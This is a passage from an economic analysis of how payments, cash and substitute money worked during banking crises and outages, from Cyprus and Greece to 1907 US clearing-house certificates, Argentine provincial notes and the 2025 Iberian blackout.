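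Some of the missing 40% must be due to people buying less, rather than sellers refusing cards. In April 2013, when the banks were open throughout, card spending was still only about 150 million, calculated from CyprusProfile's *Credit card payments up by 12% in April 2014* (2014). CyprusProfile also says most sellers accepted only cash during the crisis. That is consistent with the card spending figures if most card spending was in supermarkets and other large shops, which were the least likely to refuse cards.

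Restocking shelves was harder than paying at the till. A representative of the supermarkets' association told Reuters that most suppliers to supermarkets had stopped giving credit or accepting cheques. The Irish Times' *Cash is king among traders* also reported that suppliers were refusing cheques. A kiosk's suppliers compromised by asking for about half the price in cash, and Cyprus Airways agreed with its creditors to pay when the banks reopened. A car parts dealer couldn't get his goods because his foreign suppliers were holding them until he paid by transfer, and the banks were closed.

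These arrangements resembled the Irish ones but covered much less. An Irish supermarket could accept a cheque because its customer's deposit would still be there when the banks reopened, but Cypriot suppliers could not count on that.

Cash machines often ran out, and on 21 March Laiki cut its daily withdrawal limit from about 700 euros to 260. Shops normally collected bags of coins when they paid in their takings, so with the banks closed they ran short of change. AP's reporter watched a shopkeeper who was short of change turn away a customer who wanted a lighter. Many older people had a bank book but no card, so they couldn't withdraw their money.

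*When Cards and ATM's are the only choice* (Efthymiou and Michael, 2013), a timeline of the fortnight, describes the country as living solely on cash machines and cards. Those were the only bank services that remained, but the description leaves out the supplier's credit and the notes people already had.

### Greeks switch to cards

Greeks made few card payments before the controls. IOBE puts the number at 13 per person in 2015, 28 in 2016 and an estimated 53 in 2017. It also says card payments rose sixfold between 2014 and 2017, which implies eight or nine per person in 2014. Debit cards accounted for most of the increase. In 2016, Greeks were still well below the EU average of 117.

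Law 4446/2016 was another cause, alongside the controls. It required taxpayers to make a share of their spending electronically, starting at 10% for the lowest incomes, or pay more income tax. It also required shops and professionals to accept cards, and the first 85 trades had to comply by the end of July 2017.

IOBE used two methods to separate the effects of the controls and the law. It first fitted a statistical model of card use to monthly data for 2014–2017, marking the months when each applied and accounting for consumption, prices and GDP. Both had a significant effect, but the controls had a larger one. It then fitted the model only to data up to December 2016, forecast card use in 2017 without the law, and compared the forecast with actual use. By the end of 2017, the law was adding about 110 million card payments a year, worth 3 billion euros.

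That is about ten payments per resident, or at most a quarter of the rise since 2014. Card use was already growing by about 18% a year in the first half of 2015, and growth at that pace would have added about six more by 2017. The controls probably account for most of the rest, though the division cannot be exact because the law came into force while they were still in place and affected people who were by then used to cards. Danchev, Gatopoulos and Vettas find in *Penetration of Digital Payments in Greece after Capital Controls*, the journal version of the research, that the law had its clearest effect in the second half of 2017, after the first deadline for shops.

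Interviews support the idea that the change in payment habits lasted. For *When the bank is closed, the cash is king; ... not!*, a Bangor University working paper, Litsiou and Nikolopoulos (2019) interviewed people about their households' payments three times, six months apart. People moved mainly to debit cards, then to online banking and, to a lesser extent, credit cards, which left some households deeper in debt. They used more cash during the three-week bank closure, but that did not last. Repeating the interviews over a year helps distinguish habits from emergency measures. Litsiou and Nikolopoulos accept that such interviews can hardly give statistically significant results, so the study can't show how many Greeks switched.

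The habit of paying by card survived. IOBE's *Digital payments in Greece after the pandemic era* finds 20 times as many card payments in 2022 as in 2014, although by then the pandemic had also pushed people towards cards.

### What the controls cost Greece

Greek output fell by only 0.3% in 2015, according to *Deposit Flight and Capital Controls*, an Oxford discussion paper (Priftis and Rousakis, 2017). As late as October, the International Monetary Fund expected a fall of 2.3%. Compared with a year earlier, household spending was up 2.4% in the second quarter and down 1.3% in the third, so the capital controls may well have hurt the economy, but far less than forecasters feared.

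Preparation helped. *Pre-emptive actions by the household and business sectors limit the recessionary impact*, by economists at the National Bank of Greece, a commercial bank, notes that firms had withdrawn 39% of their deposits since November 2014 and had raised their imports of materials by an estimated 11.7% in the first half of 2015 to build up stocks. Koutras also credits a good tourist season, which brought in 13 billion euros, much of it in cash.

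Priftis and Rousakis offer another explanation, based on a mathematical model. In their model, households keep their savings as deposits, cash or capital, and buy goods from a formal and an informal sector. Informal goods include those sold without a receipt, and households must pay for them in cash:

p × c ≤ m

where p is the price of informal goods, c the amount bought and m the cash held. The model represents fear of leaving the euro as a fall in the return that people expect on deposits. They respond by withdrawing money and spending some of it. Capital controls then appear as a higher cost of holding cash. Households hold less of it, buy fewer informal goods and buy slightly more formal ones, which are the ones that GDP statistics count. In a second version the controls also make capital costlier to hold. Deposits then fall less, but the total stock of capital shrinks, and output drops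 with it.

The shift to formal goods is plausible, and revenue from value added tax rose at the time, but the shift is largely built into the model because only informal goods require cash. Priftis and Rousakis also assumed the size of the controls, choosing it so that cash holdings would fall by about a quarter. Koutras, perhaps using a different measure, reports that cash outside the banks fell only from 50 billion euros in June to 48.5 billion in November. Firms in the model need only labour and capital, so it leaves out paying for imports, the problem Greek companies complained about most.

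Kotidis and colleagues studied that problem. Importers had to send a committee their records of earlier import payments and wait days or weeks for an answer. After 20 July the central committee dealt only with transfers above 100,000 euros a day, and committees inside the banks handled the rest. Imports fell by an average of 15% and exports by 8% in the second half of 2015. Imports may have fallen partly because firms were using up stocks they had bought in the spring.

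The study's main test partly avoids this problem. It covered 120 large firms, which accounted for about 35% of Greek imports, and measured each firm's reliance on Greek banks by how much it had paid for imports through them in late 2014, relative to its size. Among firms importing the same product in the same month, those that relied more on Greek banks cut their imports by an extra 3.2% for each standard deviation of reliance. This result would still be misleading if the more reliant firms had also stockpiled more beforehand.

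Even with permission to pay, Greek importers had trouble getting the letters of credit they often used. In a letter of credit, the importer's bank promises to pay the exporter once the goods are shipped. Foreign banks no longer trusted such promises from Greek banks and wanted the full sum in cash as security. Firms without enough cash to cover their letters of credit were 15% less likely to get a new one, and those they did get were 45% smaller. Their ordinary bank loans did not shrink in the same way, which suggests that the problem was the banks' guarantees rather than a general shortage of credit. According to the International Chamber of Commerce, exporters refused letters of credit from Cypriot banks in 2013 although no rule prevented their use.

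Exports suffered in turn because factories lacked foreign materials, as Kotidis and Malliaropulos show in *Why exports adjust*.

These trade studies don't cover small firms, and the evidence on those firms comes from surveys. The non-profit Endeavor Greece surveyed 300 businesses in the last week of the closure, according to the Greek newspaper Proto Thema. Sales had fallen markedly at 60% of them, 45% were paying suppliers late, and 11% had stopped production. Nearly half had accounts abroad, so the businesses surveyed were probably better connected than the average corner shop.

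The strain continued after the banks reopened. NBG's *Survey of Greek SMEs* (2016) found that about 36% of small and medium-sized firms had been relying on reserves held outside Greek bank accounts, which had run out after a year and a half of controls. About a third said they would restart frozen investments, worth around a billion euros in total, within six months of the controls ending. Firms don't always carry out such plans, and NBG, as a bank, had its own reasons to want the controls lifted.

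### Why Greek shops could accept cards

Fear of losing deposits does not by itself explain why cards did better in Greece. Kotidis and colleagues say that fears that Greece would leave the euro peaked when the controls were announced. In the Endeavor survey, 15% of firms accepted only cash.

A more convincing difference is that Greek shops could still use their card takings while bank branches were closed. A grocer could take card payments on Monday and pay a Greek dairy online that evening. In Cyprus the takings stayed in the bank for up to 12 days while politicians debated how much of people's deposits to take. When the banks reopened, the central bank cancelled pending payments and told customers to submit them again. Greeks also had large reserves of notes for traders who insisted on cash, and three years of controls in which to get used to paying by card.

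If this explanation is right, Cypriot card use should have recovered once transfers resumed. It rose from about 4.6 million euros a day in March to 5 million in April, but people may have been catching up on postponed shopping.

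## Who issues substitute money, and when do people accept it?

Neither Greece nor Cyprus printed a substitute for the euro. In other crises, banks, employers, local governments and clubs have issued their own notes, known as scrip, and many shops have taken them. A shopkeeper can safely accept such a note if the issuer will take it back at face value for a tax, a loan repayment or goods. A shopkeeper who owes the issuer nothing can pass the note to someone who does. This works only while the issuer prints no more notes than people need for those payments.

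### Banks fill the gap in 1907

The United States had no central bank in 1907 and no quick way to create more dollars when depositors wanted cash. According to Federal Reserve History's *The Panic of 1907*, the full crisis began on 22 October, when the Knickerbocker Trust, a New York firm much like a bank, stopped paying depositors after they had withdrawn nearly $8 million.

Four days later the New York Clearing House, through which the city's banks settled their debts to each other, started issuing loan certificates. According to the banker James Cannon's history for the National Monetary Commission (1910), a bank pledged loans and securities to the clearing house and received certificates for up to 75% of their market value. Other member banks had to accept these in settlement. A bank that owed the others $1 million could pay in certificates and keep that much cash for its depositors.

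The certificates were expensive to keep outstanding because the borrowing bank paid 6% interest, and a higher rate if it had not repaid the loan by the due date, one to three months later (Tallman and Moen, 2007, *Liquidity Creation without a Lender of Last Resort*). The last certificates were returned on 28 March 1908.

New York's certificates were no use for buying groceries, since the smallest was for $5,000 and the law forbade their use as ordinary money. Other cities printed small bank cheques for the public. The Commission's history gives these details:

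| City | Smallest denomination | Backing | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | $5,000 | Assets worth at least 133% of the certificates | $88.4 million at the peak |
| Chicago | $1 | Loan certificates, with 133% of their value in assets behind them | About $7.5 million |
| Cincinnati | $2 | Assets worth at least 120% of the cheques | About $2 million |
| Canton, Ohio | $1 | The issuing bank's promise | About $200,000 |

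Chicago's banks agreed to issue their small cheques on 6 November, about two weeks after the Knickerbocker closed. Cincinnati had its cheques ready at about the same time, and its newspapers printed a list of more than 300 merchants willing to take them.

Small denominations mattered as much as good backing. Employers in Canton first paid wages in cheques for $5, $10 and $20. Workers spent them on small purchases and took the change in cash, so the shops ran out of cash and the banks had to issue cheques for smaller sums. Birmingham, Alabama, had faced the same problem in the panic of 1893. Customers there disliked the clearing-house notes until they found that shops accepted them for goods and banks accepted them for deposits and loan repayments. They then began buying small items to get real money in change, and merchants asked for smaller notes, eventually as small as 25 cents.

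The notes were useful because people could repay bank loans with them. *Clearinghouse Certificates during the Great Depression* (Thies, 2020) describes how a typical note begins as a loan to an employer, who pays it out in wages. A worker spends it at a shop, and the shopkeeper uses it to repay a bank loan, which takes the note out of circulation. Suppose a town's banks issue $50,000 of notes while local businesses have $200,000 of loans to repay over the next three months. A shop with too many notes can easily find a borrower who wants them. If the banks had issued $500,000, at least $300,000 could not be used to repay loans during those months, and some holders would sell at a discount.

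The economist A. Piatt Andrew surveyed these substitutes in 1908. Thies gives his totals as $238 million in clearing-house certificates and $96 million in other scrip, the largest part of which was employers' payroll cheques. The combined $334 million included New York's large certificates, so much of it never reached the public. Timberlake (2014) writes in *Clearing House Currency* that Andrew thought the substitutes had "worked effectively" and prevented many bankruptcies.

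Some workers who were paid in scrip feared that their employers were cheating them and went on strike, according to the Society of Paper Money Collectors' *Panic Scrip Issues of 1893, 1907 and 1914*.

Cash was still worth more than a claim on a bank. *Hoarding in the Panic of 1907* (Andrew, 1908) found that the cash premium in New York lasted two months and reached 4%. It is harder to establish whether shops accepted the cheques at a discount. Several merchants in Cincinnati instead allowed up to 5% extra to customers who paid with them, presumably to attract business.

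The certificates did not end the panic alone. Thies cites research in which the cash premium fell from about 5% to 1% soon after New York issued certificates, but does not say in which panic. For 1907, Tallman and Moen find that only the interest rate on stock-market loans eased within a few weeks. The other signs of distress returned to normal after more than $100 million of gold had arrived from abroad and the banks had resumed full cash payments. They call the certificates "bridge loans", which seems right, because the certificates let New York's banks keep lending during the weeks it took to ship the gold.

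Cannon, who chaired the committee that issued New York's certificates in 1907, reports that the city had redeemed every certificate issued since 1860 without losing a dollar. He was not a neutral source, but Tallman and Moen confirmed his collateral figures against the committee's reports. The small notes probably broke federal law. Timberlake quotes a former bank regulator who said the government had chosen not to prosecute after similar issues in 1893.

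### Frozen deposits and unpaid taxes in 1933

By the next great banking crisis, the country had a central bank, the Federal Reserve. In March 1933 President Roosevelt closed every bank for ten days, according to the Cleveland Fed's *Stamp Scrip* (2008), and clearing houses prepared to issue certificates, as they had in 1907. Gatch's *Local Money in the United States during the Great Depression* reports that about 30 clearing houses printed certificates and some 15 issued them. They soon stopped because the Emergency Banking Act of 9 March made it easier for the Federal Reserve to issue real dollars against banks' assets.

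Thies, writing in a journal of free-market economics, blames the federal government for preventing the banks from issuing hundreds of millions more in certificates. Gatch says the Treasury secretary did consent to clearing-house certificates, but late, and opposed a plan for scrip across New York State. The government was clearly unenthusiastic, but ordinary dollars were due within days, so most of the extra certificates would have been little used.

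Much of the scrip of the 1930s was unrelated to those ten days, as local banks had been failing for years. After the only bank in Tenino, Washington, closed in 1931, the chamber of commerce issued notes printed on thin pieces of spruce and backed by the deposits frozen there. In Springfield, Illinois, a committee of bank staff gave notes to 75 firms in proportion to the deposits they pledged. When the bank holiday threatened the March payroll in New Bedford, Massachusetts, 24 companies paid their workers with matching cheques for $1, $2 and $5, drawn on three local banks. Local shops accepted the cheques at face value, but the national chains refused them.

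Property owners were not paying their local taxes, and more than 2,000 municipalities had defaulted on their debts by 1933. Many local governments paid their staff with notes that people could later use to pay local taxes. Atlantic City, New Jersey, did so in 1932, and Thies quotes a newspaper report that people had used much of the money issued this way to pay overdue taxes. Detroit, Cleveland and Toledo each issued millions of dollars' worth of notes, and some local governments' notes were still circulating in the late 1930s.

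Governments in the South and West often issued warrants instead. These paid interest but had no fixed repayment date, and they were awkward to spend because they were usually for odd amounts. They traded well below face value. A promise to pay whenever tax revenue came in was worth less than a note people could use to pay that year's taxes.

No one knows how much scrip there was. Gatch mentions a contemporary estimate of nearly $1 billion, while Thies cites a newspaper figure of about 500,000 users in early 1933. Together these imply nearly $2,000 per user, more than most workers earned in a year, so the two figures can hardly cover the same scrip. The $1 billion estimate may include every note issued over several years.

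### One note from a teacher's wage to a tax bill

Argentina's provinces used the same method as Atlantic City on a larger scale. They could not print pesos, which the national government had fixed at one to the dollar. A few had paid their bills with small-denomination bonds in the 1980s. In July 2001, when the province of Buenos Aires was close to stopping payments, its governor decided to pay staff and suppliers with a similar bond, the patacón.

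The province issued its notes months before the deposit freeze of early December 2001, when the national government limited cash withdrawals to 250 pesos a week to stop a run on the banks. People could still pay from their accounts by card or transfer. The freeze made banknotes scarcer and must have made provincial notes more useful, but the provinces first issued them because they had run out of revenue.

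Suppose a teacher in La Plata, the provincial capital, receives 100 patacones as part of her salary and spends them on groceries. The grocer owes the province 100 pesos in tax and pays with the patacones, which cancels the debt. In effect, the teacher and the grocer each lent the province 100 pesos while they held the patacones. But the province has received no pesos, so it will probably have to pay the teacher in patacones again next month.

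The grocer can safely accept as many patacones as it owes in provincial tax. Suppose it receives 1,000 a month and owes 600. If its wholesaler refuses the other 400, the grocer may have to sell them for pesos at 15% below face value, which brings in 340. It then has 940 pesos' worth of value from 1,000 in sales. It could raise its prices by about 6% for customers who pay in patacones, or refuse any beyond the first 600.

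A spokesman for the water company Azurix said it would take "only as many patacones as we need" to pay the province (Taipei Times, 2001). The electricity company Edenor had not agreed to take any.

The 15% discount in the example is a real figure from *Hard Times Tarnish a Sterling Symbol*, a news report from the patacón's first week. The article also describes angry workers burning the notes in bins and a teacher complaining that many merchants would not take them. The discount may have narrowed later, as people found out who would accept the notes.

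The national government then issued its own note, the Lecop, to help the provinces pay their debts. Buenos Aires signed up in September 2001, and Buenos Aires Province's *Ley 12774* provided for the Lecop to replace the patacón. *National Bonds*, on the collectors' site Billetes Argentinos, reports that the Lecop traded at a substantial discount despite its national backing. It also notes that people had to pay most taxes wholly or partly in pesos and that utilities limited the share of a bill they could pay in Lecops. These restrictions left holders with fewer ways to use the notes at full value.

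The economist Bruno Théret argues that the public will accept such notes only if the issuer guarantees their face value. People also accept them more readily when others do, so a grocer will take more notes if the wholesaler takes them too. Colacelli and Blackburn (2009), in *Secondary currency*, surveyed individuals in Argentina in 2002 and 2003, and their results supported monetary theory's predictions about what makes a second currency acceptable. Surveys made while people were using these notes are better evidence than the memories that much of the Irish account relies on.

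Argentina's substitute notes ended when the national government replaced them. Before leaving office in May 2003, President Eduardo Duhalde agreed with nine provinces to retire billions of pesos' worth of the notes, including nine of the ten issues in circulation, according to Central Banking's *Argentine gov't to withdraw quasi-currencies*.

### How the barter credits lost their value

Argentina's barter clubs came closer to making money from nothing. The first began in 1995 with 30 members, according to *The Rise and Fall of the Great Bartering Network* (Valente, 2002). Members sold each other goods and services for paper credits. The clubs' founders issued these credits, according to *Les « clubs de troc » argentins* (Ould-Ahmed, 2010). A plumber could fix a baker's sink and spend the credits on someone else's vegetables. People joined in huge numbers when the economy collapsed, but by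 November 2002 the network had shrunk as fast as it had grown. Valente blames inflation, speculation, shortages, forged credits and a drop in membership.

Over-issue and forgery do the same thing to prices. If everyone spends each credit once a week, the average price will be roughly:

price = credits in circulation ÷ goods on sale

Suppose a club has 10,000 credits and 10,000 loaves a week, so a loaf costs one credit. If the organisers print 5,000 more credits and forgers add another 5,000, the price rises to two. Some bakers then leave because their earnings buy less, so the supply falls to 8,000 loaves and the price rises to 2.5 credits. A member who had saved 100 credits can now buy 40 loaves instead of 100. If the club orders everyone to keep charging one credit, the bread will sell out and latecomers will get nothing.

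Sellers may also refuse all credits if they can't tell real ones from forgeries. Forgery prevents even honest organisers from knowing how many credits are in circulation.

A bank could reduce the amount of its scrip in circulation by collecting its loans, and a province could do so by collecting the notes as taxes and not spending them again. A barter club had no comparable claim on its members. None of them had to get credits by a deadline to keep a house or a shop, so nothing supported the credits' value once members stopped wanting them.

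The clubs also changed how they issued credits before the crash. The first national network let its regional groups issue credits in a common unit (Saiag 2013, *Considering monetary federalism from the Argentinian trueque (1995-2002)*), while later systems put one body in charge. A local group that issues too many credits can buy other groups' goods and leave them with the inflation, while a central issuer that does so can cause inflation for every group at once. Gómez (2012) finds in *Sustainability of the Argentine Complementary Currency Systems* that some networks survived the fall better than others, so better management may have helped.

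The clubs also could not supply everything their members needed. A baker paid in credits still has to buy flour, probably with pesos. Ould-Ahmed's title calls the credit dependent on the peso economy, and that dependence probably limited the clubs most.

### Can communities make their own money?

Local issuers can print substitute money, but in most of these cases its value came from an institution that already existed. Tenino's wooden notes were a way to spend deposits stuck in a bank, New Bedford's cheques were claims on three banks, and the patacón depended on a tax office. Willacoochee, Georgia, set up a clearing house during the era of bank panics although it had only one bank. Judging by Timberlake's account, the clearing house was using that bank's credit under another name. Ireland's cheques needed no new issuer, but they too relied on banks that would eventually pay.

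The best American examples of communities doing more of the work themselves were much smaller. In Minneapolis, the Organized Unemployed, a group led by a clergyman, issued about $60,000 of scrip between September 1932 and June 1933. Members earned it by working and spent it at the group's store on goods they had produced. Another group, with workshops and farms in six western states, made selected members personally liable for redeeming up to 1,000 units of its currency each. Holders could pursue those members if the group failed, a protection Argentina's clubs seem to have lacked.

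Issuers of stamp scrip tried to make the users pay for redemption. In most American versions, each person who spent a note had to buy a stamp and stick it on, and after 36 or 52 stamps, stamp sales had raised enough to redeem the note in dollars. Gatch says the stamping was a nuisance and that people had every incentive to skip it. Each missing stamp left less money for redemption.

Setting up a new system of substitute money also took time. New York's bankers could issue certificates four days after the Knickerbocker closed because they already had a clearing house, a loan committee's rules from earlier panics and assets to pledge. Argentina's barter network had been running for six years before the deposit freeze. A town with no such system when its banks closed would probably have to rely on shop credit for weeks while it worked out who could issue notes and how many.

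It would also need reliable records. Springfield's committee could issue notes against frozen deposits because bank staff could look up what each firm had. If an attack had corrupted those accounts, tax notes would have been a safer choice, as long as the city still knew who owed it tax.

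## What fails when power and telephone networks go down?

A power cut leaves no time to print substitute money. At 12:33 on Monday 28 April 2025, the electricity failed across mainland Spain and Portugal. Power returned to some areas by late afternoon, but to others only in the early hours of Tuesday. In many places, phone and internet connections took another two hours to return. Until then, people had only the cash they were already carrying, and many bought less.

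The most detailed account covers Spain, where Cremades and colleagues at the Banco de España, the central bank, compared payments on the day of the power failure minute by minute with those of Monday 7 April. They chose that date because it avoided Easter week and the two mornings were almost identical until the power failed. From noon to the end of the day, card payments came to 340 million euros, 55% less than the 757 million on 7 April.

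### Which shops could still sell?

At the worst moments, small shops took over 80% fewer card payments than usual, partly because many had closed. Large retailers took almost as many as usual in the early afternoon and fell behind only later. The kind of business also made a difference:

| Card payments from noon | 7 April (€m) | 28 April (€m) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large food and distribution firms | 225 | 147 | −35% |
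| Hotels | 32 | 19 | −41% |
| Petrol stations | 43 | 23 | −46% |
| Restaurants | 69 | 26 | −62% |
| Supermarkets | 46 | 17 | −63% |
| Other retail trade | 148 | 45 | −69% |

The large food and distribution firms' share of card spending rose from 30% on the normal afternoon to 43% during the blackout. The supermarkets in the table are presumably smaller. People needed groceries from both, so the difference probably depended on which shops could stay open.

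Card payments failed in the blackout mainly because other shop equipment and the network went down, not because terminals ran out of battery. Redsys, the card processor, says a terminal generally lasts about 24 hours in normal use and 72 on standby, which is longer than the blackout. But a butcher with a fully charged terminal still can't weigh the meat or produce a bill, because the scales and computer have no power. Even if the butcher guesses a price, the terminal usually has to reach the customer's bank for approval, and the network is down.

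Large retailers were more likely to have generators, according to a central bank survey. Some could also approve card payments offline, or had stand-alone terminals that took payments and issued invoices. A few shops gained customers from others that had closed.

Cremades and colleagues infer from normal spending in the early afternoon that the large retailers' payment systems worked, and that the later shortfall came from fewer shoppers or less to sell. That seems likely, but the totals cannot prove it, because they would have looked much the same if some large shops had shut and others had gained their customers.

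### Why settlement carried on

Every shop needs electricity to trade, but clearing and settlement need it in only a few buildings. The processors had spare servers and their own power and kept running, as did the national clearing system. The euro area central banks' settlement computers are in Italy and Germany, which the blackout did not reach.

These systems also had less to process. The big banks kept their mobile apps running on backup power at headquarters, but customers without a connection could not use them. Payments by Bizum, the phone transfer service, fell by more than 75% during the blackout. The infrastructure for instant transfers had problems once, in the late afternoon, when its main and alternative communications providers both had trouble at the same time.

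The number of ordinary bank transfers did not fall significantly. On the day of the blackout, 33% of them settled the same day, against a monthly average of 20%. Cremades and colleagues suggest that the later batches, which settle the next day, may have been smaller than usual. This can explain only part of the increase, because if the same-day morning batches had been of normal size, the total would have had to fall by about 40% to produce that share. The morning batches were probably larger than usual, perhaps because firms were paying wages at the end of the month.

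European rules require payment systems to plan for interruptions, and Cremades and colleagues partly credit those rules for keeping the systems running. Corner shops, however, are not required to own generators. A clearing system can therefore work almost normally while card spending falls by more than half for the afternoon.

### Cash without cash machines

When the blackout began, fewer than 4% of Spain's cash machines had an alternative source of power. Most of the others have a battery that lasts 10 to 20 minutes, just long enough to shut down safely. González Constán (2026) reports in *How do we pay when the power goes out?* that some machines with power and a connection ran out of notes, while others went out of service with notes still inside. Withdrawals fell by 34% over the whole day, which includes the morning before the blackout and the evening in areas that recovered early.

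González Constán, who works in the central bank's cash department, credits cash with getting people through the emergency. Cash certainly helped those who had it, and many must have been carrying some, since 57% of people in Spain used it in shops every day in 2025. But no one measured how much they bought with it, and they could not use it at shops that had closed for lack of light or working scales.

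On 29 and 30 April, banks and cash-in-transit companies refilled the cash machines, starting with those in key locations. They collected 15% more cash from the central bank than on the same days of 2024. Withdrawals were more than double their normal level on both days, so the banks presumably supplied much of the cash from stocks they already held.

### Why the commercial banks' estimates are lower

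Two large Spanish banks studied their own customers and found smaller falls in spending. BBVA Research's *The blackout in real time* (2025) estimates that card spending fell by 41%. CaixaBank Research's *The economic impact of the blackout in detail* estimates that total household spending fell by 34%. The estimates cover different hours and different kinds of spending.

| Source | What it measured | Compared with | Fall |
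|---|---|---|---|
| Cremades and colleagues | Card payments in Spain from noon | 7 April 2025 | 55% |
| BBVA Research | Card spending that day by customers in affected areas | Mondays in April 2024 | 41% |
| CaixaBank Research | In-person card spending that day on the mainland | Recent Mondays, and areas that kept their power | 42% |
| CaixaBank Research | All household spending that day in Spain | Recent Mondays, and areas that kept their power | 34% |

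The card figures nearly agree if we account for the morning. If a quarter of a normal day's card spending happens before noon, and spending was normal that morning but 55% below normal for the rest of the day, then spending over the whole day fell by 41%.

CaixaBank's figure of 34% is lower because it includes transfers and direct debits, which the blackout hardly affected. The bank also cannot see what people buy with notes, so it estimates cash spending from cash machine withdrawals. This method is unreliable for a day when people were spending notes they already had, so households may have bought more than the estimate implies.

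BBVA compares its figures with the previous year's, so any growth in card use since then would hide part of the fall. The same is true of the 44% fall in Bizum payments and the 25% fall in cash withdrawals that Carta and Moreno Azofra (2025), in *28A*, report for the bank's customers in the affected areas. The central bank's figure for the fall in Bizum payments is much larger, partly because it covers the blackout itself.

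CaixaBank used the islands and Spain's two North African cities, Ceuta and Melilla, to estimate what mainlanders would have spent in shops that Monday. But the islanders' online spending also fell, probably because the websites' servers were on the mainland, and BBVA found that card spending fell 7% where the power had stayed on.

### Lost or only postponed?

Cremades and colleagues found that card payments were 9% higher on 29 April and 33% higher on 30 April than on the same weekdays a week earlier. They conclude that this increase made up for only part of the loss. The true recovery may have been even smaller, because 30 April was the eve of a public holiday and some of the extra shopping would have happened anyway.

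CaixaBank's method partly avoids this problem, since the islands had the same holiday. By its estimate, the rebound reduced the loss in household spending from 34% of a normal Monday to 15%. So people postponed a little over half of the missing purchases and gave up the rest, at least for those two days. Galicia recovered only 30% of the lost spending, while some central and north-eastern regions recovered more than 60%.

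Restaurants could recover very little of their lost sales, because few people eat an extra meal out to make up for one they missed. CaixaBank Research's *Spain's catering sector kicks off the year on a good footing* (2025) estimates that restaurants lost up to 57% of the day's spending, because the power failed just before lunch and often stayed off until after dinner.

Cash withdrawals rose by 114% and 105% on the two days after the blackout. The combined increase was more than six times Monday's shortfall, so most of it cannot have been for postponed shopping. People were probably also building up a reserve in case the power failed again. Bizum payments rose by 78% and 132%, also far more than the number missed, but the totals do not show what the payments were for.

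CaixaBank puts the final cost at less than 400 million euros, or under 0.1 percentage points of the quarter's GDP. The estimate assumes the blackout affected only household consumption, so it leaves out any lasting loss to factories and exporters.

### Canada, where the lights stayed on

A telecoms failure can stop payments even when shops have electricity. On 8 July 2022, the Canadian company Rogers made a configuration error while upgrading its network, and the resulting flood of data crashed its core routers, according to BIV's *CRTC posts independent report on Rogers outage*. More than 12 million customers lost service for up to 26 hours, according to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024).

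One of those customers was Interac, which runs Canada's debit card network and a popular service for sending money between accounts. Both services went down on a day when Canadians would normally have made nearly 25 million transactions through them. Interac had paid for backup circuits, but these also depended on Rogers (Interac, 2023). It finished adding a second telecoms company in June 2023.

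Shops here had working tills and plenty to sell but could not reach the central payment systems, whereas in Spain those systems had kept running while the tills failed. Backup power and spare servers are not enough if every connection to them runs through the same company.

Many Canadians switched to credit cards, which use other networks. The owner of Chez Angela, a bakery in Brandon, told Global News (2022) that credit cards were the main form of payment that day, though cash sales also rose. A coffee shop owner looked after regulars who had only a debit card. Other shops accepted only cash, and one customer told Global News she happened to have some and would carry $100 from then on.

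Getting more cash was harder. BNN Bloomberg's *Banks, Payments Hit as Rogers Suffers Major Network Failure in Canada* reports that the Rogers outage affected Royal Bank of Canada's cash machines, card terminals and online banking. People therefore depended on the notes they already had and the machines that still worked. The outage ended before deliveries of new notes could have made much difference.

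The head of a small-business federation told Global News that some firms had lost thousands of dollars. That is a lobby group's estimate for its worst-hit members. The total loss is unknown because Canada has no minute-by-minute data like Spain's.

### Puerto Rico, where notes were hard to deliver

Hurricane Maria cut power to all of Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017 and disrupted payments for weeks, compared with an afternoon in Spain. Evertec, which processes card payments on the island, kept its computers running without interruption on diesel generators until early November. Yet payments fell to less than 10% of normal in the last ten days of September, according to *Gone With the Wind*, a report in the trade publication Digital Transactions.

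Card payments recovered faster than the electricity supply. Evertec's *EVTC Q3 2017 Earnings Call* (2017) reported that power generation in October was at about 20% of normal, while card and other transactions were at 45% of the previous year's level. Later that month, the *BPOP Q3 2017 Earnings Call* (2017) of Popular, the island's leading bank, reported generation at about 30% and its customers' card payments at about 60%.

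This was probably because spending moved to businesses with power. Evertec said payments had shifted towards national retailers, petrol stations and supermarkets, and that the average purchase was larger because people were stocking up. Many smaller businesses stayed closed, and those that opened without a reliable connection often steered customers towards cash.

Employers also began paying wages in cash, and banks' daily cash orders rose to as much as eight times normal, according to American Banker's *Fed's emergency cash plan swings into action in Puerto Rico*. The Federal Reserve had already stored about $350 million in Puerto Rico, the local financial commissioner told VACB Community Banker (2018), a bankers' magazine. That was roughly $100 per resident.

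This reserve mattered because no commercial flights could land for days. A chartered plane carrying notes left Florida on 26 September. The damaged airports could handle planes only in daylight, which ruled out flights from New York, the usual source of Puerto Rico's cash. The Federal Reserve's Miami office took over under an existing emergency plan and sent $670 million in two weeks, according to the Atlanta Fed (2018). Over September and October, the Fed supplied more than $1 billion, seven times as much as in the same months of 2016.

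The island soon had enough notes, but people still queued for hours. Armoured vans had to carry the cash along blocked roads from the central depot to bank branches, and many branches had no power when the vans arrived. A week after the storm, Popular had 53 of its 168 branches open and 150 of its 635 cash machines working. By its October call, it had 137 branches and 397 machines working.

In the first days, a couple of Popular's branches had no working systems. They gave $100 to anyone with the bank's debit card who signed a handwritten IOU. Some customers asked for less because they knew they did not have $100 in their accounts. The bank lost less than $5,000 on these IOUs.

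Popular's deposits in Puerto Rico rose by more than $900 million in the weeks after the storm, despite heavy demand for cash, so Puerto Ricans do not seem to have feared that the bank would fail.

### Venezuela, where cash was already short

Venezuelans had few usable notes even before their power failed on 7 March 2019. Hyperinflation had made the bolívar almost worthless, and people normally paid by card even for bread, according to *'We've returned to the Middle Ages'* (2019), an AFP report in the Buenos Aires Times. The national blackout lasted five days, and the UN refugee agency's *Hoja informativa* (2019) describes long power cuts throughout the rest of the month.

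When the card terminals stopped, almost nobody in Caracas had enough bolívar notes to buy a coffee, according to Caracas Chronicles' *Caracas Drinks the Dollar Kool-Aid* (2019). Banks allowed only small withdrawals. Some shops refused bolívares and demanded dollars, euros or Colombian pesos, according to Caracas Chronicles' *Caracas Stopped at the Edge of Mayhem… For Now* (2019).

Other sellers let customers pay later. One Caracas shop owner let customers take food and pay once bank transfers worked again, and Pulse Kenya's *Race against time in blackout-hit Venezuela to save food stocks* describes a market seller who accepted a similar promise. Hyperinflation made this expensive for sellers, because bolívares paid a week late would buy less.

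Credit and foreign notes made up for only part of the lost trade. Crónica Uno reports that sellers of refrigerated food lost more than 90% of their sales because they could take only cash, although many had also closed their cold rooms to keep the stock from spoiling. In the coastal town of Ocumare de la Costa, people resorted to barter.

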